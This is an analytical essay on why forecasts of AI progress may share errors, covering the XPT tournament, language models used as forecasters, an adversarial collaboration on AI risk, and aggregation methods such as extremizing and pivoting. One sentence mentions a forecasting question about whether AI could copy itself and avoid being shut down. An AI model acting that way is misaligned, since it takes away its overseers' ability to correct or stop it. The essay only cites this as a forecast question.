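The four AI outcomes in the XPT all depended on how quickly language models improved, so one surprise about that could have produced all of them. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be the product of their probabilities, about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters', and either group would look hopeless. But if the other three always happened whenever the least likely one did, the chance would equal the lowest probability in each list, 8.6% for experts and 2.3% for superforecasters. In that case, an expert could have been unlucky rather than badly wrong.

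We can learn even less from a single large event. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, until then one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Suppose one forecaster had given this a 2% chance of happening in 2026 and another had given it 40%. Their errors would be −0.98 and −0.60. Both are negative because the event happened, and both would have been positive if it hadn't. Comparing signs would therefore count the two forecasters as wrong together, even though they disagreed sharply about AI.

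Testing whether forecasters' errors are correlated requires questions on which they could err in different directions for different reasons. The climate questions add a little of this variety to the XPT. The experts' and superforecasters' medians were too low on AI progress and too high on climate technology, so the two groups' errors moved together. The AI Digest survey also contains errors in both directions, but these are errors of the median forecast. Measuring correlation would require tracking the same individuals across questions.

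How accurate forecasters appear also depends on the choice of examples. The XPT's four AI questions attracted attention because the outcomes were startling. Someone who looked only at FrontierMath and RE-Bench would conclude that forecasters had become very good at predicting AI.

### Language models as forecasters

Many forecasters can now ask a language model for a probability at any time. If the model is wrong, their errors could become correlated even if they never meet or read the same scenario. Spiro tested whether different models make the same errors, and then whether those errors had spread to people's forecasts.

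In the first part, the three models answered the 568 Metaculus questions with a number and no reasoning. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, but this could have come entirely from scoring the models against the same outcomes, since even random answers can produce a correlation that high.

The problem is worse when forecasts contain little information about the outcome, because most of each error then comes from the outcome itself, which all the models share. Spiro's results suggest that the models' forecasts did contain little. He removed 154 questions on which all three models had been extremely confident and correct, since the answers might have been in their training data. On the remaining 414, GPT-4o's average squared error was 0.242 and Gemini's was 0.248, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Claude did somewhat better, at 0.212, and the Metaculus community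 much better, at 0.100. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because some of the removed questions were presumably just easy.

For the second part, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He worked as follows:

1. He took the community's last forecast before 1 November 2022 and its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The difference is the shift he wanted to explain.
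2. He subtracted the earlier forecast from the eventual outcome, counted as 1 or 0. This shows which way the truth would pull the community.
3. He subtracted the earlier forecast from the language models' forecast. This shows which way the models would pull it.
4. He used a regression, which estimates how much each pull contributes to the shift when the other stays the same.

The community had moved towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But people tend to move towards the truth as they learn more about a question, and the models' forecasts also tend to lie in that direction. After accounting for this, Spiro estimated that the community moved 0.061 of the distance to the outcome and 0.023 of the distance to the models' forecast. The second figure was too small to distinguish from zero.

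For example, suppose the community gave an event 40%, the models gave it 70%, and it later happened. The outcome is then 60 points above the community's forecast, and the models' forecast is 30 points above it. The regression predicts a rise of about 3.7 points from the first gap and about 0.7 from the second, minus a general downward drift of 1.5 points, so the community's forecast should end up near 43%.

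Spiro's study did not detect an influence, but this does not rule one out. If the true effect was as large as his estimate, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The plausible range for the models' contribution ran from slightly below zero to 0.073, which would be about 2 points in the example. Spiro suggests that around 500 questions would be enough for a reliable test. Based on his own margin of error, the number is closer to 1,300, because uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions.

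Spiro's result is also weak evidence about forecasters in 2026. The later forecasts came from about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people can have made a habit of consulting it. The models he used were released after February 2023, so the Metaculus forecasters could not have consulted them.

Spiro also compared the subjects on which people and models made their largest errors. Before ChatGPT, the patterns were very similar. Both people and models overestimated the probability of technological events by about 25 percentage points. Spiro infers that the models learned human biases, which is plausible because they learned from human writing. But he compared only five subjects, and the technology figure for people came from 16 questions. The resemblance disappeared after ChatGPT, but that comparison used even fewer questions, so the change could easily have been due to chance.

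AI forecasters have also improved greatly since those models came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The institute has to extrapolate to make this comparison because it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Still, a forecaster who consults a good system today has much more to gain than one who asked GPT-4o for a number. Consulting such a system will probably make individual forecasts more accurate, but it could still make them more alike.

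### Whether newer models make the same mistakes

Shared mistakes are easier to detect on questions with more than one wrong answer. Two forecasters who both get a yes/no question wrong must have given the same answer, but two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Kim, Garg and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models using two leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than chance would produce. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

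This suggests that errors could become more correlated as models improve. A group whose members consult different leading models may therefore get less varied answers than they would expect from using different brands. However, the models were answering test questions, and models that give the same wrong answer on a test won't necessarily make the same wrong forecast.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found something similar in 15 small models that estimated quantities. The average errors of two different models on the same question had a correlation of 0.83. As with yes/no questions, some of this comes from the shared answer. All the models guessed too high for small quantities and too low for large ones, which would make their errors correlate even if the models had nothing else in common. After the researchers removed this trend, the correlation was still between 0.60 and 0.69. Although this is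 lower than Spiro's 0.77, it is stronger evidence of shared mistakes.

Mixing models helped only slightly. Teams of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made up of copies of one of them, but no mixture beat the most accurate model on its own. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Fortuna and Bertalanič did not find that models from the same family were noticeably more alike.

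Aitchison and colleagues used real forecasting questions and much stronger models. GPT-5, from an American company, and Kimi K2.5, from a Chinese one, both gave probabilities close to Gemini 3 Pro's. Combining GPT-5 with Gemini improved on the better of the two by at most 0.6 points, on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100. Adding a model the researchers had trained specifically to forecast improved the score by about 2.7 points. So models don't have to forecast alike, and training one differently can make it more useful to a group.

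The researchers measured how similar the forecasts were, not how similar their errors were. They also gathered research on each question in advance and put it in a fixed prompt. Models that read the same research should give similar answers. An experiment that gave each model different research could show how much of the similarity comes from the models themselves.

### The comparison nobody has made

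None of these datasets separates people who took part in a scenario exercise from people who did not. Everyone in the XPT joined the same debate, except a sample of the public who were much less accurate to begin with. Epoch AI divided AI Digest's respondents by when they expected HLMI, LEAP reports results separately for experts, superforecasters and the public, and Spiro compared forecasts made at different times. Any of these groups could include people who had attended exercises, but the data cannot show whether the exercises affected their errors.

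The XPT could answer a closely related question, because participants gave forecasts at every stage. A researcher could calculate how correlated their errors were when they had worked alone and after each round of discussion. The first team stage would be especially useful, because superforecasters and experts had so far talked only within their own groups. If discussion spreads mistakes, error correlation should have risen within each group first, and between the groups only after the organisers merged the teams. News that reached everyone during those months would tend to raise both correlations at once.

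Only 38 questions have resolved so far, and each participant had to answer only a random selection of the shorter-range ones, so many pairs of forecasters will have few questions in common. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

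## Ways to keep forecasts independent

Organisers who want people to learn from an exercise without all making the same mistake can collect forecasts before anyone talks, keep groups apart, invite people who disagree, or correct the average afterwards. Researchers have tested each of these methods, though mostly on questions unrelated to AI.

### Separate forecasts and separate groups

The easiest option is to have everyone write down a forecast before the exercise begins. On Estimize, averages were usually more accurate when users forecast without seeing anyone else's numbers, but individual forecasts were more accurate when users had seen them. An organiser who keeps forecasts from before and after the exercise can average the first set and use the second when relying on one person's forecast.

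It is probably better not to read the first forecasts aloud, because groups often bargain over the preferences their members arrived with instead of discussing what each member knows (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006, *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*).

First forecasts also leave out whatever people could have learned from one another. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested a way to keep some of that learning. They asked 5,180 people at a live event eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower:

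1. Everyone answered all eight questions alone, with 20 seconds for each.
2. People formed groups of five, and each group had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions.
3. Everyone answered all eight questions alone again.

The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. With that many people, random mistakes cancel almost completely, so most of the remaining error was a bias they shared. Discussion reduced this bias. On the questions that nobody discussed, second answers improved the average by less than 3%, so thinking twice helped little on its own.

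Members of each group ended up with more similar answers, but the groups' averages moved further apart. When the researchers averaged a handful of revised answers, the error was 26% lower if each answer came from a different group than if they used whole groups. The formula for the variance of a mean shows why. Suppose two people's errors have a correlation of 0.6 if they talked in the same group and 0.1 if they did not. The average of five answers from one group then has 68% of the error variance of a single answer, compared with 28% for five answers from different groups.

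The result rests on only four discussed questions, and the large audience doesn't make up for that. Group size may matter too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work in which small groups were more likely than large ones to find the truth, depending on how biased people were at the start. Navajas and colleagues also didn't give the groups anything to read. If all the groups had started from the same scenario, the scenario's mistakes could have entered every group's answer, and choosing people from different groups would not have cancelled them.

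### Assigned and real disagreement

An organiser can also build opposition into the discussion. In devil's advocacy, the organiser assigns one person to attack the group's plan. In dialectical inquiry, someone develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions and the group debates the two. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis as evidence that such techniques improve group decisions. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that both work better than relying on unchallenged expert advice. But both techniques also make the discussion more orderly, which could explain some of the improvement.

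Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile with four job candidates to isolate the effect of disagreement. One candidate was the best, but nobody could tell this from their own facts, and the other three looked equally good. This let the researchers form groups whose members disagreed but were all wrong. Groups that disagreed chose the best candidate significantly more often than groups that agreed on a wrong one, which hardly ever did. Groups that disagreed did better still if one member had preferred the best candidate from the start. A single dissenter helped about as much as three different preferences. Disagreement seems to have helped mainly by making people discuss the candidates more thoroughly.

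Stasser and Titus tried something similar in their original experiment, but it did not help. Only 12% of groups chose the best candidate when members' facts pointed to different wrong choices, compared with 24% when the facts all pointed to the same wrong choice. However, this was a poor test because giving members conflicting facts did not reliably make them disagree.

Training people to discuss better may not be enough. In Klocke's *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups* (2007), exercises about common biases got groups to discuss more information but did not improve their decisions, whereas real disagreement did. Assigned and real dissent may work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option when members already disagreed and one also played devil's advocate.

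An organiser would therefore probably do better to invite someone who expects slow AI progress than to ask a believer in fast progress to play the sceptic. These experiments tested decisions and did not measure error correlation, so applying their results to forecasts is an inference. Also, in a hidden-profile experiment someone in the group always has the facts the others lack, which may not be true of a group forecasting AI in 2035.

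### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, after the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with extreme views on AI for what it called an adversarial collaboration. Eleven were sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were experts concerned about it. The concerned experts came through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, participants read, forecast and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

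The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments. The project also had no comparison group, and people chosen for extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones when asked again, so the debate may have caused little of even this small convergence.

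The two camps did share some beliefs, though, and they could be wrong about those together. Both put the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100 at about 90%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk, so a mistake that a few respected colleagues accepted could still spread through a whole camp.

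The project also produced a list of questions whose answers would change participants' minds, which later exercises could use. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Most of the concerned group's best questions were about alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. An exercise designed by either group alone could easily have left out what mattered most to the other.

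### Extremizing

After people have made their forecasts, an analyst can still correct the average by extremizing it, which means pushing the probability away from 50%, towards 0% or 100%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why averages tend to be too cautious. Someone who should say 98% has much more room to err downwards than upwards, so random mistakes pull the average towards the middle. Forecasters also give probabilities closer to 50% because each knows there is evidence they haven't seen. Taking the median instead of the mean solves only the first problem.

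Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate the role of evidence with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin:

1. Someone draws a coin at random. The odds that it has two heads are 1 to 1.
2. Each of two forecasters sees a flip come up heads. A two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one to do this, so the odds become 2 to 1, and both forecasters say 2/3.
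3. If they saw different flips, the odds should double twice, to 4 to 1, and the right answer is 4/5.
4. If they saw the same flip, the odds should double only once, and the right answer is still 2/3.

The average forecast is 2/3 in both cases. Squaring the odds, a simple form of extremizing, raises it to 4/5. The result is right if the forecasters saw different flips and overconfident if they saw the same one. The analyst can't tell which happened from the forecasts alone.

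Satopää and colleagues conclude that forecasts from close collaborators need little extremizing, and *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) extends this conclusion to forecasts of quantities. So an analyst should extremize less after a joint scenario exercise than before it. Extremizing has improved real forecasts, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes one version as state of the art. But *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that analysts have to choose how much to extremize, and the amount that suited past questions about geopolitics may not suit questions about AI.

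Extremizing can also push the average forecast in the wrong direction. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that, strictly speaking, the push should be away from the probability people started with, which need not be 50%. Suppose an event starts with a 5% chance, and separate pieces of evidence lead two forecasters to each say 10%. Together, the evidence supports about 19%, but pushing their average away from 50% would move it below 10%.

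Extremizing makes the error from a shared false assumption worse. Suppose the basket really held nine fair coins for every two-headed one, but both forecasters believed the numbers were equal. If each forecaster saw a separate flip of the same coin land heads, the correct probability that it was two-headed would be about 31%. The forecasters' average would be 67%, and extremizing would raise it to 80%.

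### Pivoting

In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) proposed asking each person for a forecast and for a guess at everyone else's average forecast. People with private evidence know that others have not seen it, so their guesses about others stay closer to the shared evidence than their own forecasts do. The gap between the two shows whether the shared evidence is raising or lowering the forecasts.

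For example, suppose many forecasters have read a scenario that predicts a milestone for 2030, but the milestone will arrive in 2036. Each forecaster also has private evidence, which is right on average, and gives that evidence and the scenario equal weight.

1. The forecasts average 2033, halfway between 2030 and 2036.
2. Each forecaster expects the others to have private evidence too, and the best guess at what it shows is the forecaster's own date. So each predicts that the others will land halfway between the scenario's date and their own. These predictions average 2031.5.
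3. The gap between the two averages is 1.5 years. Palley and Soll's simplest correction, the minimal pivot, adds the gap to the average forecast and gives 2034.5.
4. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, adds the gap twice, which gives 2036.

The last answer is exactly right only because the forecasters gave the two kinds of evidence equal weight. Rilling proved that, in this model, adding the gap twice is the largest such correction that never makes a large group's average less accurate in expectation. He then tested it on data from twelve experiments, with tasks such as guessing calories and predicting basketball games. The correction beat the plain average in all twelve, significantly in ten. Error fell by about 9% for calories and 27% in one coin-flipping task, but only about 3% for one round of basketball games.

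People don't behave quite as the model assumes. In Palley and Soll's coin experiments, both the forecasts and the guesses about others' forecasts drifted towards 50%, and the minimal pivot helped less with heavily biased coins. Organisers would also have to ask for the guesses before showing anyone the group's average, because people who have seen the average can repeat it, and the gap that the method relies on then mostly disappears.

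Pivoting can't correct for information that none of the forecasters has. If they all know only the scenario, they forecast 2030 and expect everyone else to do the same, so there is no gap and no correction. If their private evidence all rests on one mistaken assumption and points to 2033, adding the gap twice moves the average to 2033, which is still three years too early.

A shared bias can also make people rely more on one another. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), groups whose first estimates leaned further in one direction later made larger errors in all three versions of the experiment. Their members also gave more weight to their peers' estimates, presumably because those estimates seemed to confirm what they already thought. No formula applied to such a group's answers can give a reason to doubt them, so someone outside the group has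 to question them.

### What independence costs

Forecasters who work apart can't correct one another, and they repeat the same research. Institutions that rely on separate forecasts may also make plans that don't fit together. Suppose a chip designer prepares for a new generation of chips in 2027, a toolmaker in 2030 and a factory owner in 2033. The designer then has to wait six years for a factory. If all three had planned for 2030, none would have had to wait, even if only the toolmaker had thought 2030 the most likely date.

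According to Sarma and colleagues, the Semiconductor Industry Association used Moore's law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies, investors and governments planned around those roadmaps. Gordon Moore observed that companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to the pace the law predicted. Sarma and colleagues think that shared AI timelines could similarly help coordinate safety research, infrastructure and preparations for regulation.

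A regulator who prepares for advanced AI in 2030 has much less control over its arrival than chip makers had over their own progress. If every agency plans for the same date and AI arrives sooner, they will all be late. A government could avoid some of this risk by separating its planning date from its forecasts. Every department might prepare for 2030 while forecasters continue to publish their own dates, and the government could move the planning date when enough of those forecasts changed.

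### A trial for AI scenarios

None of these studies shows whether a common AI scenario makes forecasters' errors more correlated. A randomised trial could:

1. The organisers recruit 450 people, slightly more than answered AI Digest's survey. Each person privately forecasts 40 quantities whose values will be known within a year.
2. The organisers randomly form 90 groups of five and assign 30 groups to each of three arms. In the first arm, every group reads the same scenario. In the second, each group reads a different scenario, by writers who have not seen one another's drafts. In the third, nobody reads a scenario.
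3. Every group discusses the future of AI for the same length of time, without contact with other groups.
4. Everyone privately forecasts the same 40 quantities again.
5. Once the outcomes are known, the organisers calculate each person's errors and put them on a common scale, so that a question about billions of dollars doesn't swamp one about percentages.

The common scenario should be picked at random from the 30 written for the second arm. Otherwise, a difference between the arms might arise only because one scenario was better written or better informed. The questions should cover subjects that can surprise people in different ways, such as benchmark scores, company revenue, electricity use and export controls. The participants' own votes should not settle any of the questions.

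The table shows what the organisers might find in an invented case where each person's private evidence has an error variance of 1 and every scenario is equally precise. Unpredictable variation in the outcomes adds another 1. The figures are for many people, each from a different group.

| Arm | Squared error of one person | Squared error of the average forecast | Spread (variance) | Error correlation |
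|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scenario | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Separate scenarios | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Common scenario | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.83 |

Both kinds of scenario improve individual forecasts equally, but the common scenario makes the average forecast less accurate. An organiser who measured only individual error would miss this harm. Forecasts also converge in the second arm, which someone measuring only spread might mistake for a problem, although the average there is as accurate as without scenarios.

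Real results could be quite different, especially if the common scenario corrected a bias that participants already shared. So the organisers should also check whether each arm's errors tend to be in one direction, which a correlation coefficient can miss.

The units of this trial are groups, not individual people. If one engineer persuades four colleagues, the organisers have collected the same opinion five times. If the errors of people in the same group have a correlation of 0.5, five people count as about 1.7 independent ones, and the 150 people in an arm count as 50. An analyst who treated them as 150 independent people would too often mistake a chance difference for a real one.

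For the same reason, the analyst should measure error correlation between people in different groups. Members of the same group may make similar errors because they talked, whatever they read, while people from different groups in the first arm shared only the scenario during the trial. Thirty groups make 435 pairs of groups, but each group belongs to 29 of them, so the pairs are not independent either. Rather than treat them as independent, the analyst could reshuffle whole groups among the arms thousands of times and count how often chance produces a difference as large as the observed one.

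When every arm forecasts the same questions, a surprise such as an earthquake affects them all equally. In the table, such surprises add 1.00 to the squared error of each arm's average. Subtracting the no-scenario arm's squared error removes this amount, leaving 0.25 for the common scenario and 0 for the separate scenarios.

The subtraction works less well for the correlation coefficient, which rises from 0.50 to 0.67 in the second arm even though people in different groups share no more error than before. It rises because their private errors have shrunk, so surprises in the outcomes make up more of the remaining error. The analyst should therefore compare the amount of shared error as well as the correlation.

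One trial would still depend on one common scenario and one year. If AI happened to advance unusually fast that year, a scenario with fast progress would look good on every benchmark question, however many people took part. The organisers would need to repeat the trial with other scenarios and in other years.

Many participants would already have read *AI 2027* or would consult the same language models. Random assignment would spread these people across the trial's groups, but the trial would measure the effect of adding one shared source to the several they already have. If their first forecasts were already highly correlated, a new scenario might not raise the correlation much. The organisers could also include some questions about the 2030s to see whether people who converge on next year's benchmarks also converge on distant dates, though the errors on those questions couldn't be measured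 for years.
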